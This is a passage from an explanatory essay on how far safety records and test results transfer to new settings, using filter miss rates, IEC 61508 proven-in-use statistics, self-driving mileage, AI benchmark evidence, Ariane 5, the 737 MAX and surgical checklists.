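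Mukundan and colleagues raise a broader doubt about whether the change can be estimated for open-ended chat. What users type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies and the design of the interface, and writing down a probability distribution doesn't show that future conversations will follow it. They think a defensible estimate may be possible for a bounded workflow. For example, a hospital could probably predict what people will ask an appointment-booking agent better than what they will ask a general assistant.

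Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for the hospital's own records. Kaur compared the wording of prompts in two well-known sets of harmful requests with that of 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and only 0.057 against the real queries. But the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, which are the small part of ordinary traffic that a filter is meant to catch.

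### Requests that the source never contained

In the example so far, the hospital receives only the three types of harmful request that the vendor tested. Now suppose that a tenth of its harmful requests are instructions hidden in referral letters. The furniture shop receives no referral letters, so there is no measured miss rate for this type to use in the formula. If the other nine tenths keep their earlier proportions and miss rates, they contribute 0.9 × 6.0% = 5.4% to the total miss rate. The filter might miss none of the hidden instructions or all of them, so the total lies between 5.4% and 15.4%. Narrowing that range requires either testing the filter on hidden instructions or assuming that they resemble a type already tested.

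The remedy for a poor result depends on which of these problems caused it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia, whose accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people who were already hard to classify in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the existing training data may help. The same kinds of people may have different chances of being employed in the two states, in which case the developers need new data from Maryland or need to record something they had left out. Or Maryland may have groups that were rare or absent in West Virginia, in which case someone will have to survey them. Cai and colleagues' method estimates how much of the drop each cause accounts for, but it needs some outcomes from Maryland to do so, which makes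 it better suited to explaining a drop than to predicting one.

### How well reweighting has predicted real results

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested the approach on two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, covering 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted one site's result from the other's, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They also calculated ranges that should have contained the true result 95% of the time. The ranges contained it less often than that, and in some cases less often than ranges made without adjustment, because the adjusted method underestimated the remaining uncertainty.

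Results from job programmes are similar. *Is it who you are or where you are?* (2021) re-examined three sets of American welfare-to-work experiments by recalculating each site's effect as if all the sites had served the same kinds of people. Most of the variation between sites remained, and features of the sites themselves probably explained more of it than the mix of participants did. Jin and colleagues cite a finding that the measured mix of participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites in such experiments.

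Jin and colleagues do find a use for the measured differences. On a common scale, the unmeasured difference between two sites was usually no larger than the measured one. An analyst who sees a large measured difference can therefore allow a wider margin of error, even though adjusting for that difference won't remove the problem. But they limit this finding to cases like theirs, in which every laboratory was trying to follow the same protocol and the differences were accidental. It is little help to someone buying a filter, because some users will deliberately look for requests that the filter misses.

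### Early sites and showcase sites

The most instructive test involves household electricity use. Opower mails households letters on behalf of their electricity supplier, comparing their consumption with that of similar homes nearby and suggesting ways to save. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, collected 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households, and used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101.

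This case should have been easy to predict, because the letters barely varied from site to site and the first ten trials were spread around the country and included 508,000 households. Those trials found an average saving of 1.67% of electricity use. Reweighting their households to resemble those at the later sites gave a prediction of 1.66%, and a second method, which assumed that the effect changed in proportion to each characteristic, gave 1.92%. The later sites saved 1.26%. For a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The second method was less accurate than making no adjustment. It raised the forecast mainly because more homes at the later sites had electric heating, which had been associated with larger savings at the early sites.

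The early sites were self-selected in ways that the household data didn't capture. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more. Suppliers often began with their heaviest users, who had more room to cut their use. Investor-owned suppliers mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their savings were smaller. Measured characteristics of the suppliers explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites.

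No one had to mislead anyone for this to happen. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers to get their first ten, and apparently neither side knew in advance where the letters would work best. A company that did want to mislead could have quoted only its best site. Savings ranged from 0.50% to 2.63% across the 111 sites, so it could have claimed twice the average of 1.31%.

Allcott calls this site selection bias, and it can affect safety as well as electricity use. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The results were favourable and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients at those hospitals, drugs might have been better.

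A good experiment from elsewhere can be a better guide than weak local data. Allcott found that extrapolating from trials at other Opower sites was more accurate than relying on non-experimental estimates from the site in question. At Opower's first ten sites, comparing the same households before and after the letters began gave an estimated saving of 2.92%, while the trials showed 1.67%.

Effects can also shrink because the original estimate was too high. Nudges are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to scale*, compared nudge trials in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. On average, nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna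 and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

The working paper that preceded it, by DellaVigna and Linos (2020), shows how small samples do this. The median academic nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, enough to reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points. The median government nudge had 10,006, enough to detect 0.8 points. If the true effect is 2 points, a small trial will usually reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect, and researchers seldom wrote up or published the trials that fell short. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the government results, the median guess was 4 points. The nudge practitioners among them guessed 1.95, perhaps because they had seen unpublished trials.

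So most of the shrinkage in nudges came from unreliable source findings, whereas Opower's early results were accurate but came from unusual places. A vendor's case studies could easily be both unreliable and unrepresentative. The customers who agree to appear in them are probably keener and better staffed than most, and the vendor is unlikely to publicise a pilot that went badly. Reweighting by hospital size or patient age won't correct for that, and adding more case studies chosen in the same way may not help much. Allcott simulated using some of the 111 sites to predict the average of them all. Sites taken in the order they had joined gave worse predictions than randomly chosen ones until only the last 10 to 30 were missing.

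A hospital considering the filter would therefore learn more from a few customers drawn at random from the vendor's full list, including those who cancelled, than from a longer list of references. But even a random sample would cover only organisations that have already bought the product. Opower's 58 suppliers were richer and greener than the 882 that might have used the letters, and adjusting for the measurable differences lowered Allcott's estimate of first-year national savings from $1.80 billion to $1.45 billion.

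## How much does a record of safe operation count in a new setting?

The vendor of the hospital's filter had failures to count, but many safety-critical components have never had a recorded failure. Their suppliers have no failure rates to reweight and can offer only a number of hours or miles without one. Engineers have argued for decades about how much such a record is worth when the component is used in a new setting. They have mostly argued about industrial software, but the same arithmetic applies to AI models that pass a safety test without a single harmful answer.

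### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is the international standard for safety functions that depend on electronic or programmable equipment, such as a system that cools a chemical reactor when its temperature rises too fast. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a maximum rate of dangerous failure. A supplier who wants to reuse existing software can argue that it is "proven in use", meaning that its service record shows it is reliable enough for the new job.

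Suppose that the software fails at a constant rate of r per hour and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance of its running for t hours without failing is then e^(−rt). To have confidence C that the true rate is below r, an assessor needs a record so long that software with a rate of r would have had at most a 1 − C chance of producing it. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 1 − C gives

t = −ln(1 − C) / r

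The top of the fraction is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million |

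A hundred units running day and night would reach the first figure for SIL 1 in about four months, but would need more than 340 years to reach it for SIL 4.

Other sources give different versions of these figures. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, labels the same hours 90% and 95%. Bradshaw (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use" [Measuring Software]*, pointed out the error a few weeks later, and Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, uses the labels that the formula gives. Most of the hours required in the standard's table, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, are ten times higher because the table uses the strictest failure rate in each level's range.

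The table can be used to check claims that sound impressive. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls evaluating such a claim for the US nuclear regulator. A company and its partner argued that their software was suitable for new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. One installation running continuously for fifty years would accumulate about 440,000 hours. That is enough for SIL 1 at 95% confidence, but only about a seventh of what SIL 2 requires. To claim a higher level than SIL 1, the company would need many installations, all running the same version.

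The 95% confidence means that software exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of getting through the record without failing. It is not the probability that the software is good enough, which also depends on how likely that seemed before seeing the record.

### The temperature sensor

The formula holds only if the inputs have the same distribution in the new use as in the old one, every failure was detected, the software has not changed, and its chance of failing stays constant over time.

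Ladkin's 2013 paper describes a hypothetical case in which an assessor is relaxed about these conditions. A supplier sells a temperature sensor for harsh environments. A hundred of the sensors, all running version 1.4 of the software, have logged more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure, which is enough for SIL 1 even at 99% confidence. The maker of some of the sensor's supporting chips then discontinues them, and the supplier switches to newer ones after thorough documentation has satisfied everybody that they carry out the old instructions exactly as before.

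The existing sensors normally work at about 100°C. Occasionally a fault raises the temperature to 500°C and makes the air corrosive, but the plant then shuts down and the software restarts. At a new customer's plant, these conditions occur for a few hours every day. Nobody worries about this because they are within the sensor's specification.

The new chips are more sensitive to these conditions and sometimes report four errors at once. The software only has enough memory to log four simultaneous errors twice, so it crashes the third time. The sensor now fails about once every two weeks, although SIL 1 allows roughly one dangerous failure in ten years.

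The 2010 edition of the standard allowed this because it required only that the old and new uses be "sufficiently similar", and an assessor could reasonably have thought they were. Either change alone might have been harmless, since the old chips reported fewer errors and the old plants shut down before the memory could overflow. An assessor who considered the changes one at a time could therefore have approved both.

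Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of inputs be identical in the old and new settings. Some software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its safety job. If that combination never occurred in the old setting but occurs now and then in the new one, the software will fail now and then, even though the inputs match in every other respect. According to the textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, assessors can't allow for a slightly different pattern of use by slightly lowering their confidence, because software branches at many points depending on its inputs, and a small change in them can completely change what it does.

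Even the developers may not know what the software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a product whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that the product did not use it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that anyone could show that an operating system's inputs in a new use are identical to those in the old one. They treat everything that happens between start-up and shutdown as one long input, and such an input hardly ever occurs twice. They conclude that exactly the same inputs would have to recur in the new use for the record to count. This seems too strict, because two samples can come from the same distribution without sharing any items, as two opinion polls can. But it is still necessary to show that the distribution is the same, which is difficult when nothing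 repeats. Long conversations with a chatbot pose much the same problem.

In the sensor story, the supplier fixes the fault, checks the new version carefully and eventually collects another half a million failure-free hours in the harsher conditions. A customer then asks for SIL 2. The supplier honestly replies that it needs two or three more years of data, and the customer goes to a competitor that logs far less but has met the standard's formal requirements. A supplier that records less will find fewer failures, so the buyer needs to ask how the supplier would have known about one. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, a third edition of this part of the standard, still in development, revises the guidance on "proven in use" with new wording, explanations and examples.

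### Should engineers use these statistics at all?

Some engineers would abandon the method because they see no sense in giving software a failure rate. Software doesn't wear out, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, quotes Littlewood's answer in order to attack it. Littlewood agrees that the program is predictable, but argues that using probability is justified because nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail. Tudor replies that this only shows that the world is messy. Littlewood's argument seems stronger, since people routinely use probabilities for events whose causes are fixed but unknown.

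Daniels and Tudor's more practical objection is that the chance of failure is often not constant. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016 would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that their examples break the conditions of the model they are criticising. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, say that failing to sample all the relevant dates is a textbook mistake and does not justify giving up statistics.

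Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, goes further in *RE : Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013). She argues that any change in the software, hardware, controlled system or environment invalidates all previous experience, unless someone can prove that the change won't lead to an accident. Leveson thinks a statistical argument can't provide that proof. The inputs that trigger faults also tend to arrive together. NASA data from real aircraft showed bursts of errors, apparently when an aircraft's path came close to a boundary in the software's logic. In another study, failing hardware seems to have triggered the error-handling routines until they could no longer handle the errors.

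Leveson adds that the code that matters may have rarely run, even in software with a long record. A software package may have run millions of times while some of its error-handling routines ran once or never. The Ariane 5 rocket failed after reusing software with a good record on Ariane 4, where, in Leveson's account, the code responsible had hardly ever run.

In a reply that Leveson quotes, Ladkin says the method is mathematically sound but concedes that the conditions for using it "mostly serve to make it impractical" with real software and real systems. Ariane 5 doesn't refute the method, because the new rocket's inputs violated one of those conditions.

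The method has worked where engineers could meet its conditions. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a computer system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. The system was allowed to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, a modest target because the station had other protections. The formula requires 4,600 successes to show this with 99% confidence, and Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that the system went through 5,000 simulated demands. Such a system normally resets after each shutdown, so one demand doesn't affect the next, and it is easy to tell whether the reactor has shut down.

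Both sides accept that no feasible amount of testing could show in advance that a system will meet aviation's requirement for the worst failures, which is less than one in a billion hours. Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on careful development, and they point to nearly 30 years of good service from aircraft software built under the aviation standard DO-178. Littlewood and Strigini note that citing this record is itself a statistical argument, but one that lacks the numbers to support it.

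The defenders are right about the mathematics, but their conditions seldom allow a safety record to carry over to a new setting. If the inputs must be identical, the formula can support a claim about the next plant only when that plant is, for the software's purposes, the same as the last one. When a supplier moves a product into a different setting, Leveson's rule and Ladkin's conditions lead to nearly the same conclusion, that the old operating hours don't count as they stand.

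### Adjusting the record for new conditions

Some of the hours of safe operation may still count if engineers know how the pattern of use has changed. In a mailing-list post, *RE : Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Bishop (2013) wrote that a radically different pattern can massively increase the failure rate, but that the increase can be small if earlier testing covered the software's branches evenly.

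Bishop and Povyakalo give a simple formula for systems that respond to several types of demand. If n_i is the number of failure-free tests of type i, and p_i is that type's share of demands in the new setting, the chance of failure per demand is, with confidence C, no more than

−ln(1 − C) × (the largest value of p_i / n_i)

If the tests include each type of demand in the same proportion as actual use, this reduces to the ordinary formula. Otherwise, the type of demand with the fewest tests relative to its share of use determines the answer.

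In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which involve a certain rare demand. That demand makes up 0.2% of the expected total, and the tests support a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the rare demand rises to 10.2% of the total, the formula gives about 51 in 1,000, and an exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000. The software and its test results haven't changed, but six successes are weak evidence about a tenth of the work. Passing another 300 tests of the rare demand would restore the original figure. If the engineers didn't know which type of demand would grow, they could run 300 extra tests of each of the five types to cover any increase of up to ten percentage points.

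Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, applied a similar idea within a program by comparing how often each block of code runs in the old and new settings. One experiment used a program that decides when to shut down a reactor. When the program had been tested with mostly mid-range values, switching to mostly extreme values raised the predicted limit on its failure rate by a factor of 346. The factor was only 1.21 when the test values had been spread evenly across the range. The program had known faults, and its measured failure rates stayed within the predicted limits.

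The method assumes, among other things, that faults are equally likely in every line of code and that a faulty block fails in proportion to how often it runs. Bishop calls these assumptions debatable. They would be even harder to defend for a language model, which has no separate blocks of code for separate kinds of request. Counting tests by type of demand is more promising for language models, but it requires someone to identify the types.

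### Counting part of the record

An assessor often has some reason to believe that the new setting is no worse than the old one, but can't be sure. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for this situation. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before seeing the evidence. Few assessors could justify one, and when the record contains no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior fits them and gives the least favourable answer.

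Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, illustrate it with self-driving cars. Road accidents in the US killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Suppose that a company is 90% confident, before any road testing, that its car is 100 times safer than that. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% on a car that only just fails to match human drivers, since such a car is the hardest to expose. Each fatality-free mile shifts the odds slightly towards the safer car, and after n miles they are

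9 × e^((p − ε)n)

to 1, where p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it. For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 69 million miles. The formula for proven in use, which ignores prior beliefs, would require 275 million. With only 10% initial confidence in the car, the conservative method would require 476 million.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, which gives the method mentioned earlier for carrying over part of a vehicle's record, extends this to two settings. In its numerical example, from August 2026, the same vehicle drives in the same city, first in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that the second season is no worse than the first. The assessor needs to establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Under these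 assumptions, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the first season replace about 120 from the second.

The benefit of more winter driving also levels off, because it can make the assessor surer about winter but can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. The paper uses illustrative inputs and omits its proof, so its ratio of eight old scenarios to one new one shouldn't be applied generally.

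Zhao and colleagues found that a company with a safe driving record in one city can need more miles to support the same safety claim in a second city than it needed in the first. Suppose a company's self-driving car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in City A, enough to establish with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe there as a human driver. The company now wants to claim the same for City B. If it is certain that City B is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million. If it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what it needed in City A, where it started with none.

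City A needed only 69 million miles because the company began with 90% confidence that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers there. For City B, it has only the weaker belief that conditions are probably no worse, so discarding the City A record and starting again would not by itself reduce the requirement to 69 million miles. That distance would be enough if the company could justify the stronger belief about City B directly.

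More driving in City A doesn't necessarily help either. At 80% confidence, the number of miles needed in City B first falls as the City A record grows, then rises. An extremely long clean record, which Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true", suggests that the car is nearly perfect in City A. The least favourable explanation is then that the car suits City A unusually well and falls just short in City B, which the 20% doubt allows.

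This result depends on a deliberately pessimistic method, and an assessor who could say more about how the cities differ would get a better answer. Even so, it suggests that comparing the two cities' weather, roads and traffic could be much cheaper than driving more miles. If the comparison raised a company's confidence that City B is no worse from 80% to 99%, the company would need to drive about 150 million fewer miles.

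### Clean test results for AI models

An AI model that gives no harmful answers to a set of test prompts also has a failure-free record, though usually a short one. With 520 clean answers, the proven-in-use formula gives 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 1 in 174, which still allows up to about 5,800 harmful answers per million. The formula's conditions also apply, so the prompts must resemble what users will send, the grader must catch every harmful answer, and the tested model must be the version the company will release.

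Kaur's calculation for a benchmark of the same size, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. A clean result barely distinguishes a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 (the likelihood ratio is 0.77, and 1 would be no evidence), but it is strong evidence for a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100. A clean result can therefore be good evidence about a common harm, such as insulting language, but almost no evidence about a rare one.

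Kaur also calculates how one harmful answer among the 520 would change the odds. If the true rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, one harmful answer raises the odds of the higher rate over the lower by a factor of about 1.5. If it is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, one harmful answer favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. A report of one failure may therefore be more reassuring than it sounds, at least when the harm is mild enough for a rate of 1 in 200 to be tolerable.

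Larger tests help only up to a point. Suppose a lab can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and wants to know whether a model's rate of some harm is a given figure or half that figure. If the higher figure is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test that finds no harm will cut the odds in its favor by less than half. Kaur concludes that, for the rarest and most serious harms, labs should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

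A skilled team's failure to make a model misbehave may provide some evidence that the model is safe. In an invented example, a team succeeds nine times in ten if the model has a certain weakness and once in ten if it doesn't. One failed attempt by this team divides the odds of the weakness by nine. If the model caused harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts with the weakness and 1 in 2,000 without it, it would take about 4,400 prompts without harm to lower the odds as much. But a failed attempt provides no evidence if the team would succeed nine times in ten whether or not the model had the weakness. A lab that cites a failed attack as evidence of safety therefore needs to show that the same team, using the same methods, usually succeeds against models known to have the weakness and usually fails against models known not to have it.

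## Why have safety measures with good records failed after being moved?

The European rocket Ariane 5 is probably the best-known case of a good record that did not carry over, and the official inquiry explains how competent engineers came to rely on that record. Two hospital programmes that improved patient safety, or appeared to, also disappointed people who copied them. In each case it helps to ask what the earlier success had established, how the new setting differed, who could have known about the difference, and what test would have revealed it.

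### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The system had worked well on Ariane 4, and its design, especially its software, was practically the same on Ariane 5. The rocket carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software.

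Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. This routine had no use once the rocket was in the air, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier Arianes, if controllers halted the countdown in its last few seconds, a normal realignment would take at least 45 minutes and they might miss a short launch window. Leaving the routine running let them restart the countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. Its engineers kept it anyway for "commonality", presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

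The routine calculated a value related to horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert. The standby unit shut down, and about a twentieth of a second later the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that it broke up.

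The engineers had considered this kind of error and identified seven variables that might cause it. They protected only four because they wanted to keep the unit's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The reasons for leaving the three variables unprotected were not in the source code, so outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption.

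Ariane 4's flights had therefore shown only that the software worked at Ariane 4's speeds. Leveson's explanation, that the code responsible had hardly ever run, needs some qualification. Controllers had used the restart feature only once, but the conversion itself apparently ran after every lift-off with this type of unit. It had never received a number that large. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have strengthened the case for using the software on Ariane 5, because none of them would have reached Ariane 5's speeds.

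The standby unit gave no protection either. According to the board, the Ariane programme had a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. If each unit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns were independent, both would fail on one flight in a million. But two units running the same software will both fail on any input the software can't handle, so a second unit adds almost no protection against a design error. The specification also required a unit to shut down after any software error, which makes sense if a working backup is available. On this flight, both units shut down even though their hardware was working.

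The facts needed to predict the failure were available, but different people held them. Those who planned the flight knew the trajectory, and those who wrote the software could have worked out the highest speed it would tolerate. The unit's specification included neither the trajectory nor the speed limit. The board thought every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits. Somebody could then have compared the unit's limits with the planned trajectory.

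Two tests could have exposed the fault. The supplier could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight. It tested the unit rigorously in other ways, beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but the specification didn't include a trajectory to simulate. The project could also have included the real units in its simulations of complete flights. It planned to do so at first, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, because the engineers doubted that the test signals would be precise enough and considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments but saw a definite risk in treating the units as validated by tests of the units alone or by previous use on Ariane 4. A software model can only reproduce faults that its makers know about. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with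 the actual trajectory, and it failed just as it had in flight.

According to the European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996), the programme adopted all the board's recommendations. It would simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics and improve the exchange of information between equipment makers and system designers. The makers would describe how their equipment behaves, including when it fails, and the designers would describe how they intend to use it in flight.

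Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a safety judgement can also go out of date within a single project. MCAS, a function that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, existed in a military version but was new to commercial aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing tried to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training, in effect claiming that their existing skills would carry over. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On the morning of 30 March 2016, two Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds.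 About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot did. The final version relied on a single sensor, and false sensor data contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

### The surgical checklist

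Investigators recovered both of Ariane 5's units and read their memory, and the board considered the technical cause established beyond reasonable doubt. Disappointing results in medicine are usually harder to explain. Surgeons have argued for years about why a checklist that seemed to halve deaths in one study achieved so much less in another.

The idea of a surgical checklist came largely from aviation. The World Health Organization (WHO) produced one with 19 items, which the surgical team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before leaving the operating room. For example, team members confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and introduce themselves by name and role. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. The WHO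 estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared deaths and complications in the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted one, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

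The checklist may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which excludes a halving but includes reductions large enough to be worthwhile. At the rate recorded in the study, the hospitals performed about 425,000 operations a year. If the checklist caused the drop of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate, it prevented about 250 deaths a year.

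The mix of operations doesn't explain why Ontario's results differed from the first study's. About 61% of Ontario's procedures involved no hospital stay, and deaths after such procedures are rare. But among patients who did stay in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, although the starting rate was close to the 1.5% in the first study's eight hospitals.

In 2019 the *BMJ* published a debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, between Haynes and Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the original study, and two sceptics, David Urbach and Justin Dimick. Haynes and Gawande argued that how a hospital introduces the checklist matters a great deal. The checklist is supposed to make a team communicate better, and a ministry can't achieve that by requiring hospitals to report that they used it. They also objected that the Ontario study had looked for results only three months after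 each hospital started using the checklist.

Some of the Ontario evidence fits this explanation. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported, often by a nurse in the operating room. Nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of training or special effort, but the province did not require formal team training. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations.

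Haynes and Gawande point to places that gave hospitals more help. In Scotland, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no such improvement among patients who did not have surgery. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training reduced deaths by 22%, but the state's other hospitals did not.

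Urbach and Dimick think the first estimate was inflated. The original study compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, at a time when surgery was becoming safer anyway. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them. Urbach and his colleagues argue in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that a halving of deaths was implausible from the start. Earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths, and North American hospitals had required many of the checklist's items for years.

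They are also unconvinced by studies that find a benefit only where staff used the checklist properly. At the Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed the checklist were less than half as likely to die as patients before its introduction, but patients whose teams did not use it at all were more likely to die than those earlier patients. An unused checklist cannot have caused the extra deaths, so these must mostly have been sicker patients, such as emergency cases, whose teams had no time for it. If so, the patients with completed checklists were healthier than average, and their survival is weak evidence that the checklist worked. The South Carolina result has a similar weakness, because hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme may be the ones that would have improved anyway. Deaths across the whole state did not fall measurably. Haynes and Gawande accept that such studies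 may partly identify "improvers", but reply that even highly motivated teams need tools.

By the time of the debate, researchers had published one randomised trial, in two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths, and critics objected that it left out patients whose teams had not followed the checklist.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Poor implementation may have reduced the benefit in Ontario, but that doesn't make the original halving more credible. Some of the original eight hospitals may also have had more to gain, because fewer of the checklist's items were already routine there. The Scottish result is the best evidence that careful implementation matters, though the checklist was only one part of that programme.

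The explanation that staff used the checklist badly also needs its own evidence. If a good result counts in the checklist's favour and a bad one only shows that staff used it badly, no result could count against it. Someone has to measure how staff use the checklist separately from how patients fare, and Ontario's self-reported figures of 98% or more were not enough for that. Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist at different times between June 2008 and September 2010. If the ministry had randomised the order and sent observers into a sample of operating rooms, it could have measured both how staff used the checklist and how it affected patients.

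The dispute matters less than it seems for a health minister deciding whether to make checklists compulsory. A minister can order hospitals to use checklists but can't make them enthusiastic about it. Ontario tested roughly what a minister can order, so its results are better evidence about a compulsory policy than a study of eight hospitals that worked with researchers.

Of 101 hospitals in Ontario, six had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes. Any of the six could have published an encouraging case study in good faith, even if its improvement was due to chance.

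### Matching Michigan

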